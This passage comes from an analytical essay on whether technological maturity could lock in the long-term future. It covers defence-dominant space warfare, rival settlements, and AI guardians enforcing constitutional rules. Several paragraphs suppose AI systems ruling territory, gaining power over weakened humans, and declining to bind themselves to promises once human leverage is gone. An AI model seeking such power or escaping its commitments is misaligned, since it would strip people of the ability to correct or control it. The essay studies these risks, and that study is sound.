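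Other weapons avoid this problem but have different ones. A laser gives no warning, but an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that moves unpredictably. A missile can steer, but if it travels at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the defender could see the launch about 280,000 years before the missile arrived, and would only have to push it slightly off course.

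Millidge warns in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points. His argument is strongest for wars between galaxies, where the distances are greatest, and for defenders who have spread out. A civilisation that had built everything around a few stars would be an easy target. Weapons can also shift the advantage to the attacker. *colder war* points out that fortifications could hold back an invading army, but the only defence against nuclear bombs is to dig ever deeper.

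If defenders do have the advantage, the first division of space could be permanent. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Governments might let whoever reaches a star system first keep it, or they might auction the systems. Either rule would turn a temporary lead in power or wealth into a permanent one.

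Strong defences would benefit humans only if they held territory of their own and kept control of its defences. People living in a star system ruled by an AI would gain nothing from its being impossible to conquer, because nobody outside could rescue them. Most of the weaker sides that recovered their power in earlier centuries had outside help, which strong defences would make impossible.

### Rivals who are also mature

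Distance protects settlements from each other but also prevents them from correcting each other. Two settlements 100 light years apart need 200 years to exchange a question and an answer. Across the whole Milky Way, an exchange would take up to about 200,000 years. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly doubts that one actor could dominate permanently, since even sending power and data between planets is difficult. Finnveden and colleagues reply that settlements with stable values don't need to communicate, because each could carry the same fixed procedure for settling differences when they met. That works only if both still want to follow the procedure. If one settlement's values had changed, the other might not learn of it for thousands of years.

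In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky describes competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Governments could end ageing and control everything inside their borders, yet still face attack from outside. He thinks this competition might stop if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of a several-century lead, if the major powers agreed to divide the galaxy, or if space settlements proved easier to defend than to attack. He is "far from confident" in his thinking on lock-in and calls it one of the less developed parts of his argument about this century's importance.

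Competition could also lead to a predictable future. Karnofsky describes three possible futures. In one, governments lock in whatever they like. In another, military rivalry leads the most productive and aggressive beings to fill the galaxy, a fairly predictable result that nobody chose. The third remains unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevent the other two.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* raises a similar objection to MacAskill. If several immortal powers had conflicting values, natural selection might continue among them, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life. Natural selection needs differences to act on, and error correction would prevent random copying mistakes from creating new ones. Selection could then act only on the values that already existed, until one kind had won or all of them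 were secure. But some powers might deliberately create new kinds of mind, as the reader expects, which would give selection new differences to act on.

Technologically mature rivals might also make peace more reliably than states do today. MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AI to obey a treaty, and let each other check the design. Finnveden and colleagues note that this could solve commitment problems. If humans could verify that a rising AI would keep its promises even after humans had become weak, they would no longer have the reason Fearon gives for attacking it first.

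But the two countries are roughly equal, and each has experts and AI systems that can check the other's. People would have to verify a mind that might be far more capable than theirs, or trust another AI to do it. They would also have to do this before losing their leverage, because the AI would have little reason to bind itself afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a more dangerous use of the same ability. A country could commit itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating hurt the country too. This might deter attacks very well, but a false alarm could be disastrous.

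### Possible, likely, or better for one side?

Finnveden and colleagues make a good case that permanence is possible if people solve alignment and a dominant power wants it. It is less clear how likely it is. Leaders have often tried to entrench themselves, and MacAskill expects that self-interest alone would lead them to try harder if they could live indefinitely. Dangerous new technologies would give them a respectable reason to build surveillance systems that also secured their power. Karnofsky points out that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, whereas a few years under a government that wants it might be enough to bring it about.

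But the powers that would have to agree on a permanent order have very different values, and most people might refuse to create something they could never change. Finnveden and colleagues think reaching agreement would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. They also accept that stability might come about without much effort, given technological maturity, immortality, cheap and reliable alignment, and AI that is equally good at gaining power whatever its final goals. Carlsmith argues that good values can be a handicap in competition, which is a reason to doubt the last condition.

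The arguments give even less reason to think that maturity would favour a particular arrangement. The same methods could preserve a servant arrangement, a guardian or a treaty between many powers. One possible exception is that people and AI systems might all reach similar moral conclusions if they reflected for long enough. Finnveden and colleagues say that this would make it impossible to stabilise many different sets of values in societies that kept reflecting. Even then, a society that refused to reflect could keep its values.

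Technological maturity would remove one source of change in arrangements between humans and AI. A drifting arrangement would keep whatever form it had when the pressures to change ended, and that form need not be good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which people trained powerful AI systems in the 1960s. Those systems could have preserved moral errors that many people at the time saw nothing wrong with, and today's values may contain errors too.

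What gets preserved would therefore depend on how far drift had gone by then. In Mohseni's model, exchange could support people indefinitely if technology stopped improving while AI still needed enough of their help. But technology seems much more likely to stop improving only after AI no longer needs people, because it is hard to think of work that people could do but the best possible machine could not. So the most dangerous period for humans is probably before maturity, while their leverage is shrinking and the AI systems that will enforce the final terms are still being built.

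Technological maturity might still help an arrangement that survived until then. If no further invention could shift the balance between humans and AI, one major cause of preventive war would be gone. But growth in resources could still shift the balance until the two sides had divided up everything within reach.

### Locking in the right to change

Some people would want to keep an arrangement open to change rather than preserve its details. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The AI systems that enforced its rules would stop a coup but accept the result of an election. This would require much of the same technology as a permanent dictatorship, including loyal AI and protection against outside attack.

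Openness may not last unless something protects it. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of voting to end all future votes, the right to change would have about an even chance of surviving 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. To prevent this, the founders could bar any majority from abolishing later elections. Cyprus's constitution had articles that nobody could legally change, but no one on the island was strong enough to enforce them. An AI with control of the armed forces could enforce such a rule.

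That AI would be a guardian with a narrow mandate, and its designers would have to decide whether voters could replace it. If voters could, a majority that wanted to end elections could remove the guardian first, but if they couldn't, a mistake in its design might be permanent. The designers might compromise by requiring two votes, 50 years apart, to replace it. The delay would protect elections from a sudden panic, and people could still correct the guardian eventually.

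The guardian would also need to know whether a vote was genuine. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to stay in power, obey the population, and avoid interfering with what people believe. If a new technology led people to want a different institution, the existing one would have to give up one of these aims. Obeying the vote would be right if people had changed their minds for good reasons, but the change might have come from AI systems built to persuade them, or from designers who had chosen the preferences of the new voters. To tell the difference, the guardian would need a standard for legitimate persuasion, and its founders would have to write that standard before they knew what AI could do to people's beliefs.
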